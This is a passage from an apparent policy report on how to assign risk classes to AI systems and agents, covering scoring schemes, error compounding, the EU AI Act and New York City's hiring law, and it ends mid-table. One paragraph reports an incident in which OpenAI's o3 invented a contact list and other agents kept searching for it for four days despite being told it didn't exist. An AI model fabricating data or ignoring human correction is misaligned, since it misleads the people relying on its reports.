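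Using the highest score avoids a problem with averages. In Chawla and colleagues' scheme for occupations, a rare but very dangerous task could barely affect the average if the other tasks were safer. Liu and colleagues think no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. A Tier 1 agent needs little more than documentation, basic oversight and a log of its actions. Tier 2 adds controls such as a way to shut the agent down, and Tier 3 can require outside validation and approval by the company's board.

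### One screening tool, scored twice

The table applies ARC to the language model that assesses sanctions alerts. In one version the model recommends a decision to an analyst, and in the other it clears alerts and releases the payments itself. The scores are judgements based on the published definitions and on the assumption that the bank treats its customer data as confidential.

| Dimension | Advises an analyst | Releases payments |
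|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 (analyst approves every action) | 3 (no supervision in real time) |
| Decision scope | 1 (one alert at a time) | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | 1 (separate recommendations) | 2 (clearing an alert triggers a payment) |
| Action authority | 1 (advice only) | 3 (completes transactions) |
| System reach | 1 (alert queue) | 2 (alert queue and payment system) |
| Blast radius | 1 (one analyst's work) | 2 (the payments department) |
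| Persistence | 1 (no memory between alerts) | 1 |
| Reversibility | 1 (analyst can reject the advice) | 3 (bank may not recover the money) |
| Control authority | 1 (controls no other agents) | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 (confidential) | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | 1 (doesn't combine data across alerts) | 1 |
| Data egress paths | 1 (a recommendation on a screen) | 2 (also sends payment instructions) |
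| **Total** | **13** | **23** |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** |

Seven answers change, but only the ones about autonomy, action authority and reversibility reach 3. Any one of these would move the tool from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

The bank could try to lower the tier by holding each cleared payment for an hour so that an analyst can stop it. That would reduce the scores for autonomy and reversibility to 2. But the payment would still go out if nobody acted, so the tool would keep its authority to complete transactions and stay in Tier 3. If the payment couldn't go out until an analyst approved it, all three scores would fall below 3 and the tool would return to Tier 2. The two designs differ by a single setting, which a description of the model or the task would probably leave out.

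The risk depends just as much on what happens when the tool raises no alert. The version in the table judges alerts that other software has already raised. If the bank also let the tool make the first comparison between its customers and the list, a payment that raised no alert would go straight through. A missed match would then release the money, as it did when Apple's tool missed SIS. Scoring this tool as "advice only" because it has no access to the payment system would be a serious mistake.

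#### When the tier stops changing

ARC gives regulated data a score of 3, and a bank could reasonably put its customers' records in that category. The adviser would then start in Tier 3, even with an average score of only 1.17, and giving it the power to release payments wouldn't change its tier. So the tier alone may not distinguish a tool that reads sensitive records from one that can send money to a trafficker, which is the difference that makes whole-system classification attractive. A bank that uses ARC should therefore keep all twelve scores and choose its controls from them.

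This is likely to happen often. Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent and placed four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. They expect some people to call the method too restrictive, and mention speech software in Britain's National Health Service that improved efficiency despite its high-risk features. They reply that early warnings help developers build safeguards. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that a scheme that rates so few agents as low-risk has this effect.

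One of their examples also seems to break their rules. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but score them 1 for action authority, which is meant for agents that only read or advise. Their definitions assign a 3 to full authority to execute transactions, which would move these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

The twelve dimensions also don't measure how often the agent is wrong. An agent that misjudges one in 50 real matches gets the same tier as one that misjudges one in 5,000. The bank would have to add its own test results to estimate the expected harm.

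Under whole-system classification, tariff-code software would be in a higher risk class if it files the code automatically than if a broker checks the code first and the importer can still correct the declaration. The class of a consent-form tool should depend on what the tool knows about the patient, whether a surgeon independently lists the risks, and whether the patient sees the form early enough to change their mind.

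### Costs, comparisons and changes

Assessing whole systems takes a lot of work. An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, with about 80 questions, gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes. If 2,000 clinics bought the same office assistant and each spent 35 minutes on the form, they would spend almost 1,170 hours in total, whereas one assessment of the model could serve them all.

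The real cost would be much higher, because most of the work is finding the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and departments must also consult their lawyers. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. A small clinic may have nobody who can do such an assessment.

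Much of the work doesn't need repeating, though. The vendor can answer questions about the model and its data once, leaving each clinic to describe its own permissions, users and checks. A clinic could also start with three questions: whether the assistant can act without approval, whether its output affects anyone outside the office, and whether a mistake would be hard to undo. If all three answers are no, a full assessment is probably unnecessary. For example, an assistant that orders printer paper could skip the full assessment if a secretary approves each order and the supplier accepts returns.

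Scores from different systems are also hard to compare. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that Canadian officials have revised the assessment's criteria, requirements and scoring, so a score of 50 from an early version may not mean the same as a 50 today. Answers can conflict within one assessment. Employment and Social Development Canada reported that its benefits model connects to other computer systems, which added risk points, but it then earned a point for keeping the information in a closed system with no connection to other systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may also disagree about the scores.

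Simple schemes produce classes that are easier to compare, but the comparison can mislead if the scheme mostly ignores human checks, as the EU's does. A government that wants to compare whole systems would do better to compare answers to individual questions than total scores, which may not be comparable. It could, for example, ask every department for a list of systems that can take an irreversible action without a person's approval.

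The most serious objection is that the classification goes out of date. In a few seconds, an administrator can give the screening tool permission to release payments, and the assessment on file will still describe a tool that only gives advice. Liu and colleagues accept that ARC provides only a snapshot.

The usual reply is to specify in advance which changes require a new assessment. Liu and colleagues name new integrations, wider access to data and changes in how a company deploys the agent. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment after significant modifications. A bank could define these changes more precisely with a list like the following.

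| Change | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| The tool gains permission to clear alerts or release payments | Autonomy, action authority and reversibility |
| The bank connects the tool to another system | System reach and data egress paths |
| The tool starts to remember earlier alerts | Persistence and aggregation risk |
| The vendor replaces the model | Error rate on a set of known matches |
| The number of customers doubles | Analysts' workload and the completeness of the sanctions list |
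| A payment reaches a listed party | The whole system |

This also reduces the work, since most changes affect only a few answers. The bank can enforce the first two rows through its access controls, so nobody can grant the tool a new permission until someone has approved the reassessment. This is more reliable than depending on an administrator to remember a policy.

The row about customer numbers might have helped Starling Bank, which grew for years without noticing that its sanctions list was incomplete. Regular reviews would have given the bank several chances to notice the missing names, but only if somebody had compared its list with the official one.

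Some changes have no clear starting point. Analysts may trust the tool a little more each month without an administrator changing any setting. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviews every three or six months as well as predefined triggers. Each review would cover incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in autonomy. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, but regular reviews are a sensible way to look for gradual changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also advises departments to consider more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in a fast-changing environment.

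A review based on paperwork could still miss the analysts' growing trust in the tool, because the official procedure wouldn't have changed. The bank could instead mix a few known matches into the alerts each month, have the tool recommend clearing them, and block the test payments. If the analysts used to catch nine in ten and now catch five, the bank should reassess the tool, even though its model, permissions and official job are the same.

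## Whether work can be split into parts and rated separately

A hospital might build a consent-form tool from four AI steps. The first extracts the name of the operation from the surgeon's notes, the second selects the risks to disclose, the third simplifies the wording, and the fourth files the form in the patient's record. Someone who classifies by task would rate each step and concentrate the checks on the dangerous one, probably the selection of risks. Someone who classifies by system would object that a mistake in the seemingly harmless first step can cause errors in all the others, so the risk depends on how the steps are connected.

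Rating the parts takes less work, since a vendor could rate a filing step once and reuse the rating in fifty products. But a hospital uses the whole product, so people who prefer to rate the parts still need a rule for combining the ratings.

### Averages and worst parts

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang score O\*NET's work activities and rate a task by its lowest-scoring activity rather than by the average. Their example is a task made up of five activities. AI can fully take over four of them, which involve generating simple text, so each has an automation index of 1. The fifth is physical or could have legally fatal consequences, so its index is 0. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8, which makes the task look nearly ready for automation. The minimum is 0, which reflects the fact that a person still has to stay involved.

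The equivalent rule for a risk class is that the riskiest part sets the class. If four parts have a risk of 1 and one has a risk of 5, this rule gives 5, whereas the average is 1.8. The equivalence isn't exact, because an automation index of 0 can also mean that AI can't do the activity, which is not a measure of danger.

The reasoning comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If one bad part can ruin the whole product, the quality of the other parts doesn't make up for it.

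Gao and Huang switch to an average when they combine tasks into occupations, and weight each task by its importance. An average suits their question because the tasks that AI takes over add up. For example, an editor can hand proofreading to AI and keep the rest of the job. The minimum also matters less in their results than the example suggests, because O\*NET links a task to about 1.3 activities on average, so most tasks probably have only one.

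Averages also work for estimating total harm. In the earlier clinic example, 80 bookings and 20 unchecked laboratory results cause 201.6 units of expected harm a day, or about two units per action. An insurer could use that figure to set a premium. But two units is 100 times the expected harm of a booking and a fifth of that of a laboratory result, so it doesn't help the clinic decide which actions to check.

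Chawla and colleagues scored whole occupations by averaging task risks, a method they call an optimistic baseline. They expect risk to limit the use of AI more than their scores suggest if tasks affect each other. They avoided other formulas because those would require assumptions about how each workplace connects its tasks. That is a good reason in a study of whole occupations, but a weak one for a hospital, which can find out how its own four steps connect.

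### How small error rates compound

The worst-part rule has a different weakness in that it ignores how many parts there are. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model work in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. The table applies all three rules to five steps, using the chance that each step goes right.

| Chance that each step goes right | Average | Lowest | Product |
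|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All five at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The lowest value and the product agree when one step is bad and the others are perfect. They differ when every step is slightly unreliable, which is the more common situation with AI. For a chain in which any mistake spoils the result:

chance that the result is right = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

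If each of the hospital's four steps is right 98% of the time, the whole form is right 0.98⁴ ≈ 92.2% of the time, and about one form in 13 contains a mistake. An agent that takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake in about 61% of its runs.

This calculation assumes that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice mistakes often cluster, for instance when the same badly written notes lead to mistakes in several steps. The share of forms with at least one mistake could range from 2%, if all the mistakes fell on the same forms, to 8%, if no form had more than one. The calculated figure of 7.8% is therefore close to the worst case.

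The effect appears in tariff classification, where a wrong chapter makes the whole code wrong. In Lan and colleagues' test, the best system got the chapter right for 82% of products. Among the products still correct at each step, it got the heading right for 88%, the subheading for 86% and the last four digits for 75%. These four rates average 83% and the lowest is 75%, but only 47% of the complete codes were right. The rates can be multiplied without assuming independence because each counts only products that were correct up to that point.

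Connections between steps can also reduce risk. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. A surgeon who no longer types consent forms might read the list of risks more carefully, but a rating of the typing step alone would not include that benefit.

### Mistakes that pass from step to step

The multiplication also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. With AI agents, a later step can even make the mistake look more credible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with a matching name, which other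 agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

Creating an empty file is harmless in itself, and rating that action separately would not have predicted the result. The same group had made the general point a year earlier in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025): "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

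*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the original mistake. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. In 85 of the runs, the mistake had spread beyond the part of the system where it began. Typically, an agent got something wrong about the task and passed the error to another agent, which acted on it. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents never used it.

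The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct each other. But it is good evidence that a mistake may be invisible at the step that caused it. Anyone who rates a step as low-risk because a mistake would be noticed therefore needs to consider who would notice it several steps later.

The design of the handoffs between agents greatly affects how often the system makes mistakes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain in which one model plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. Structured handoffs, with saved records of each step, markedly improved accuracy. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that passes on a booking request in free text without naming the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office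 and buys the wrong ticket. If the request is a form with a blank field for the airport, the booking agent can stop and ask.

A system's risk also depends on how its parts are arranged. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a retrieval error early in a pipeline may affect every later step, but the same error may not spread if a coordinating agent checks the results against independent evidence. This supports assessing whole systems, since the same parts can be safe in one arrangement and unsafe in another. It also gives some support to rating parts separately, because a company can design the connections between them to stop errors from spreading.

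A company may later remove the handoffs between separately rated steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that let AI carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". In their model, a firm can gain by automating a step that a person does better, because stopping for the person would interrupt the chain. A hospital might rate its extraction step as low-risk because a secretary confirms each result, but that check is the kind of interruption that a manager will want to remove.

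### The EU's rule on combined systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act mostly favour assessing combined systems as a whole. If several AI systems work together and their combined purpose or joint output materially influences an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system. If that system serves a use the Act lists as high-risk, it is high-risk, even if some of its modules could have been exempt under Article 6(3) on their own. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

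One of the draft's examples is a tool that scans visa files, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. By itself, it could pass the filter as a narrow procedural task. The vendor can no longer exempt the scanner if it adds a module that uses the text to rate each applicant's credibility. The scanner's output would then help determine the rating, and a misread date could make an applicant look dishonest.

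A procedural part can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that returns incomplete applications before anyone examines them might qualify.

Preparatory work is meant to feed a later assessment, though, so a strict reading of "feed" would leave the exemption covering very little. It would be more workable to ask whether a mistake by the part could change the decision without the official noticing. An official would notice an unreadable scan but could miss a wrong date on a clean page, so a part that could make the second mistake would not be exempt.

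The draft is also inconsistent about agents. The main paragraph on combined systems covers linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. A duplicate detector that an agent uses only for routine filing could therefore be exempt under one paragraph and high-risk under the other. The later paragraph cites a passage on an unrelated subject, so the difference may be careless drafting.

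### Lower ratings for parts of a car

Car makers have a more exact rule for splitting. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, uses ratings from A to D called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). A higher level requires more rigorous development and testing. *Functional Safety Decomposition*, an engineer's blog post, gives rear lights as an example of ASIL A and power steering, airbags and antilock brakes as examples of ASIL D.

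A part normally inherits its rating from the purposes it serves. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a requirement that serves several safety goals takes the highest rating among them. If a simple sensor serves one goal rated A and another rated D, engineers have to develop it to level D.

Engineers can lower the rating through decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. For example, one D requirement can become two B requirements, or a C and an A. This helps when a complex part can't meet the higher level, when meeting it would cost too much, or when the part's maker didn't follow the standard. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model is in a similar position to a car maker whose supplier didn't follow the standard.

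Suppose a car's power steering must never turn the wheels by itself. The car maker could build one controller to level D, or two to level B that can each cut power to the steering motor if something goes wrong. The two controllers must be sufficiently independent; otherwise, both keep the original D rating, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. If each controller misses one fault in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same fault once in a million. If a tenth of each controller's misses come from a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared power supply, both miss about one fault in 10,000, which is 100 times as many, although neither controller is less reliable. Dependence therefore matters much more for the two controllers than in a chain of steps, where it can reduce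 the share of forms with a mistake.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of automated driving, allows separate test targets for redundant channels only if the channels share no failure modes or the statistics account for the dependence between them.

This rule doesn't justify splitting every workflow. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a set of engineering slides, specifies that both parts must address the same safety goal. The two steering controllers do, because either can stop the motor. The hospital's four steps do different jobs one after another, and even perfect filing can't make up for a risk that another step left out.

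The nearest equivalent for consent forms would be for an AI tool and a surgeon to each list the risks, with the surgeon finishing her list before she sees the tool's. If she only reads the tool's list, her judgment is much less independent. A second language model may not be independent either. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

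ISO 26262 also mostly assumes that a function is safe once it is switched off, which isn't true of a self-driving car on a motorway. The consent tool can be switched off safely because the surgeon can write the form by hand. Switching off a bank's sanctions screening isn't safe, because payments to listed customers may then go through.

### A consent form in four steps

The table shows ratings for the hospital's four steps, first separately and then as parts of the tool. The ratings are judgements made for this example. The EU's rule on combined systems doesn't cover the tool, because drafting consent forms isn't a listed use.

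| Step | Mistake considered alone | Class alone | What the mistake can do in the tool | Class in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the operation | A wrong entry in a data field | Low | Produce a list of risks for the wrong operation | High |
| Select the risks | A serious risk is missing | High | Lead a patient to agree to an operation they would have refused | High |
| Simplify the wording | A risk sounds milder than it is | Medium | Lead a patient to dismiss a serious risk | Medium if someone compares the versions, otherwise high |
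| File the form | A document in the wrong folder | Low | Put an outdated form in front of the patient | Low after signing, higher before |

The first step changes the most. Suppose the surgeon plans to remove a patient's whole thyroid, but the tool extracts "removal of half the thyroid". The next step then selects the right risks for the smaller operation, so it leaves out permanently low calcium, which is a real danger after removal of the whole gland but very unlikely after removal of half. The rewording is clear and accurate, and the form goes into the right record. Three of the four steps have worked correctly, but the patient still isn't told about a serious risk.

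#### Where the mistakes get through

In an invented example, the tool prepares 10,000 forms. The extraction step names the wrong operation on 50 of them, and on 20 of those the real operation has a serious risk that the named one lacks. The selection step omits a serious risk on another 50 forms. Because only the selection step is rated high-risk by itself, the hospital has a nurse compare each list of risks with the operation named on the form. She catches 45 of the 50 omissions.

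The nurse catches none of the 20 wrong lists, because each is correct for the operation named at the top. That leaves 25 bad forms, 20 of which come from a step in the low-risk class. If the nurse also gets the surgeon's notes and spots nine in ten of the wrong operations, the number of bad forms falls to seven.

The worst-part rule would have put the tool in the right class here, since the selection step is high-risk by itself. But the hospital would still have checked the wrong thing if it had used the separate ratings to decide what to check.

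Rating a tool by its worst part can also put it in too low a class. Suppose the hospital replaces the selection step with a fixed list of risks for each operation, written and approved by its surgeons. None of the remaining AI steps is high-risk by itself, so the rule puts the tool in the medium class because of the rewording step. But the extraction step now effectively selects the risks, since the operation it identifies determines which list the tool uses.

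#### When splitting is sound

The car standard's inheritance rule suggests a better method. The hospital should give each step the class of the most serious decision that its output can affect. It can then lower the class of a step if these conditions hold:

- The step's mistakes can't reach that decision, or a check stops nearly all of them first.
- The check uses evidence that the step didn't produce or alter.
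- The step can't change the other steps' inputs, instructions or permissions.
- Tests of the joined steps show an acceptable error rate for the whole.

The second condition rules out the nurse's original check, because she used an operation name that the extraction step had produced. Car engineers face a problem similar to the third. Part 9 of the car standard, from ISO (2018), includes criteria for the coexistence of elements and the analysis of failures that depend on each other. In the hospital, a filing step that can edit patients' records might overwrite the notes that the extraction step reads next time. Giving the filing step permission only to add documents would prevent this.

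The last condition is necessary because several steps, each with an acceptably small error rate, can together spoil too many forms. A test should also put deliberate faults into the handoffs and measure whether the system contains or amplifies them, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The hospital could enter the wrong operation on 100 test forms and count how many of those errors remain at the end.

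A small design change can make a step separable. If the surgeon confirms the name of the operation before the tool does anything else, few extraction mistakes will reach later steps, and the hospital can reasonably give the extraction step a lower class. The filing step can be low-risk if it runs after the patient has signed and the system rejects a form whose patient number doesn't match the record. But if staff print the form from the record before the surgeon talks to the patient, the filing step can affect what the patient reads, so it needs a higher class.

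Rating the parts separately saves less work under these conditions. The hospital can reuse the vendor's tests of each step, but it still has to study how the steps connect, which is part of assessing the whole system.

Tariff classification can meet the conditions for separate rating fairly easily. A retailer can rate its planning tool separately from its customs declarations if the broker classifies each product again from the product's own details. If the broker starts from the tool's code, a mistake in that code can carry over into the declaration, so the retailer should rate the two steps together. Sanctions screening is harder to split because analysts review only the alerts, and a missed match doesn't raise one. Their review therefore can't justify a lower risk class for the name-matching software.

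## Who assigns the class, and whether classifiers agree

Under most of the schemes in use, organizations classify their own AI systems or models. A provider does this under the EU AI Act, a developer rates its model under its own safety framework, and a Canadian department answers the questionnaire about its own software. A vendor that wants to sell a filing step as low-risk will therefore often decide for itself whether the step's mistakes could reach a patient. These organizations also have to carry out the duties that come with a high class, and under the EU AI Act the cost is a strong reason to prefer a lower one. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on complying with the Act for one product.

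Classifiers with nothing to gain may still disagree because they read the same rule differently. If they do, an inspector who suspects a vendor of cheating will struggle to show that the class the vendor chose is wrong and not just debatable.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

A provider that uses the Article 6(3) filter to exempt its own system must write down its reasoning before selling the system. The European Commission wants this record to describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls under a listed use, which condition of the filter exempts it, and why it doesn't profile anyone.

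The vendor of the tool that scans and sorts visa files would describe the tool's purpose that way and accept that helping to examine visa applications is a listed use. The vendor would then argue that sorting is a narrow procedural task because the tool doesn't judge any document, and that the tool doesn't evaluate the applicants.

The provider also registers the system in an EU database. The provider has to send the file only if the national authority that checks products on sale asks for it, which the authority can do at any time. If the authority disagrees with the class, it can make the provider meet the high-risk requirements, and it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

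In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register but deleted two items that the 2024 text required in the entry, a short summary of why the system isn't high-risk and a list of the member states where it is available. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on, so a journalist can see that a vendor considers its tool "preparatory", but not why. The change was meant to cut costs, but it probably saves very little, since the provider still has to write the full explanation for its own files.

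These duties also apply only if the provider accepts that its system is on the list. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that "organises" benefit applications by how complete and convincing they look. If the vendor claims the filter, it leaves a register entry that somebody could question. If it makes the bolder claim that organising applications has nothing to do with assessing eligibility, it gets less scrutiny, because it doesn't have to write a file or register anything.

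### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers judge for themselves whether the way they use software to help choose whom to hire or promote triggers the law's duties. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties: an employer must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

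In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The share of covered employers that published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used software that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The range is this wide because an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

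State auditors then examined how well the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, reports that the city agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. The agency had found one problem among 32 companies. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*.

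Two public bodies rarely check the same companies, and here they reached very different conclusions. The 17 are only potential violations, though, and some companies may account for more than one. The large gap also suggests that the city agency didn't look very hard, rather than that the law was too vague to apply.

A published audit may not settle much either. Auditors compare the rates at which the software selects different groups, and by a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers. In an invented example, the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The ratio is 0.6 for each job, but if the auditor merges the data, the totals are 80 of 200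 men and 80 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1.

Similar doubts arise when public bodies report on themselves. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI. US federal agencies also classify the AI uses in their own inventories, and the White House memo lets them decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. An agency may therefore report few high-impact uses because its software is safe or because it reads the definition narrowly.

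### Attempts to apply the EU's classes

In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft EU AI Act. It took the systems from a public library of examples and asked whether each one was AI as the Act defines it, whether the Act applied to it, whether the Act prohibited it, and whether it was high-risk.

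appliedAI classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and couldn't place the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear.

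Some of the descriptions had too little detail to classify, which no change to the law could have fixed. Other cases depended on how the law was worded. For example, the drafts of the law didn't make clear whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, it doesn't. The drafts of the law were also vague about whether software that predicts when a machine will need repairs is a "safety component", a term that EU lawmakers have since narrowed.

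The 40% is therefore a historical figure. appliedAI was also urging negotiators to clarify the rules, so a large number of unclear cases helped its argument, although it named the disputed terms precisely enough for readers to judge. It expected companies to choose the high-risk class in unclear cases to be safe, while the EU institutions it spoke to thought that most of these systems could be low-risk.

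The appliedAI Institute's more recent study covers 628 German start-ups and 2,451 uses of AI. It applied the final text of the Act but not the filter, and its researchers finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the guidelines. A language model collected descriptions of the uses from the web, and five others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, voted on the class of each use. Two people then reviewed every label, and each start-up got the class of its riskiest use.

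The researchers couldn't classify 69 start-ups, or 11%. One sold software that analyses video to track how people move, and the researchers couldn't tell from its public description whether the software could also identify them. The table compares the models' votes with the final classes of the other 559. The middle risk class covers systems with transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

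| Final class | Start-ups | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 270 | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' vote matched the final class for 501 start-ups, or 89.6%. The reviewers changed the class of the other 58, lowering 57 and raising one. The models would have put 35% of the start-ups in the high-risk class, while the reviewers put 25% there. The Commission predicted in 2021 that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but that estimate counted applications rather than start-ups, and a start-up with several applications has several chances to be high-risk. The filter would probably also lower the 25%.

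The drop in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is weak evidence that the law has become easier to apply, because the two studies covered different kinds of systems and used different methods.

### Measuring agreement

A good test of agreement would have several people classify the same systems without seeing one another's answers. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind for the EU's current classes. It would also need to allow for lucky matches. Suppose two lawyers classify 100 systems, each puts ten in the high-risk class, and they have five of those in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 systems, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each picked ten systems at random would agree on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

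kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The lawyers' agreement, corrected for chance, was (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed on only five of the 15 systems that at least one of them considered high-risk.

Kappa is about 0.84 for the start-ups in the table. That would be excellent in a blind test, but the two reviewers, like Chawla and colleagues' experts, saw the models' answer before giving their own. The figure also excludes the 69 start-ups that were hardest to classify. The appliedAI Institute chose this method because it wanted a rough map of the market, and the method is reasonable for that purpose.

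Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied where people have trouble classifying AI systems. They built a web tool that turns the EU's rules into a series of questions, and 78 employees of one very large company used it. The researchers watched the first 11 and found that, when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several thought about how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. This often led them to the wrong class. People were more confident about systems with a clear purpose than about those with many functions, which suggests they may be less sure how to classify general-purpose assistants.

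Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and half of the group's answers about using the tool without help expressed confidence. The other 67 employees worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about EU product laws, which they could answer only if they knew whether any of 20 laws covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details.

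Schnitzer and colleagues' results show that honest people can classify a system too high or too low. Someone who imagines every possible misuse will tend to classify it too high, even if their employer would prefer a lower class. The researchers didn't measure whether two employees would give the same system the same class.

### When language models do the rating

A company could have a language model assign the classes cheaply, using the same instructions for every system, but the classes might depend on which model it chose. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Michelle Yin of Northwestern University describes an experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rated how exposed occupations are to AI, using the same task descriptions from the US Department of Labor. The share of occupations rated as highly exposed ranged from 14%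 to 51%, depending on the model. When Yin and her co-authors compared the ratings with local employment, higher exposure predicted job losses under one model's ratings and job gains under another's.

Part of that range may come from the cut-off. If many occupations score close to the line between medium and high, a model that scores everything slightly higher than another will rate many more of them high, even if both models rank the occupations in the same order. Risk classes have the same weakness, because the duties that apply to a system depend on which side of the line it falls.

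Yin's results are good evidence that a single model's rating is unreliable, so anyone who publishes one should show how it changes with other models. The results don't measure how much models disagree about harm. "Exposure" can mean that AI could help with a job or that it could replace the worker, and Yin thinks this vagueness may explain much of the disagreement. A narrower question, such as whether anyone could reverse a payment, might get more consistent answers.

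The results from Chawla and colleagues' six models are more direct evidence that models' risk assessments differ, at least when the question is broad. Taking a vote, as the appliedAI Institute did, reduces the influence of any one model but doesn't remove a bias they share. The institute's five models shared a tendency towards the high-risk class.

A company that benefits from a low class could also try several models and report only the one that gives the lowest class. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the models and instructions in advance, but the company would still write the description that the models classify.

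### How the units compare

None of these studies compared the five units directly, so the table is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Unit | Can an outsider check the class? | Who has the facts? | Can wording change the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector use | Partly, from the product's marketing | The provider knows the purpose, and customers know the real use | Easily, for instance by replacing "assess" with "organise" |
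| Role | Yes for licensed jobs, but rarely for others | The employer | Easily, by giving the work to another job title |
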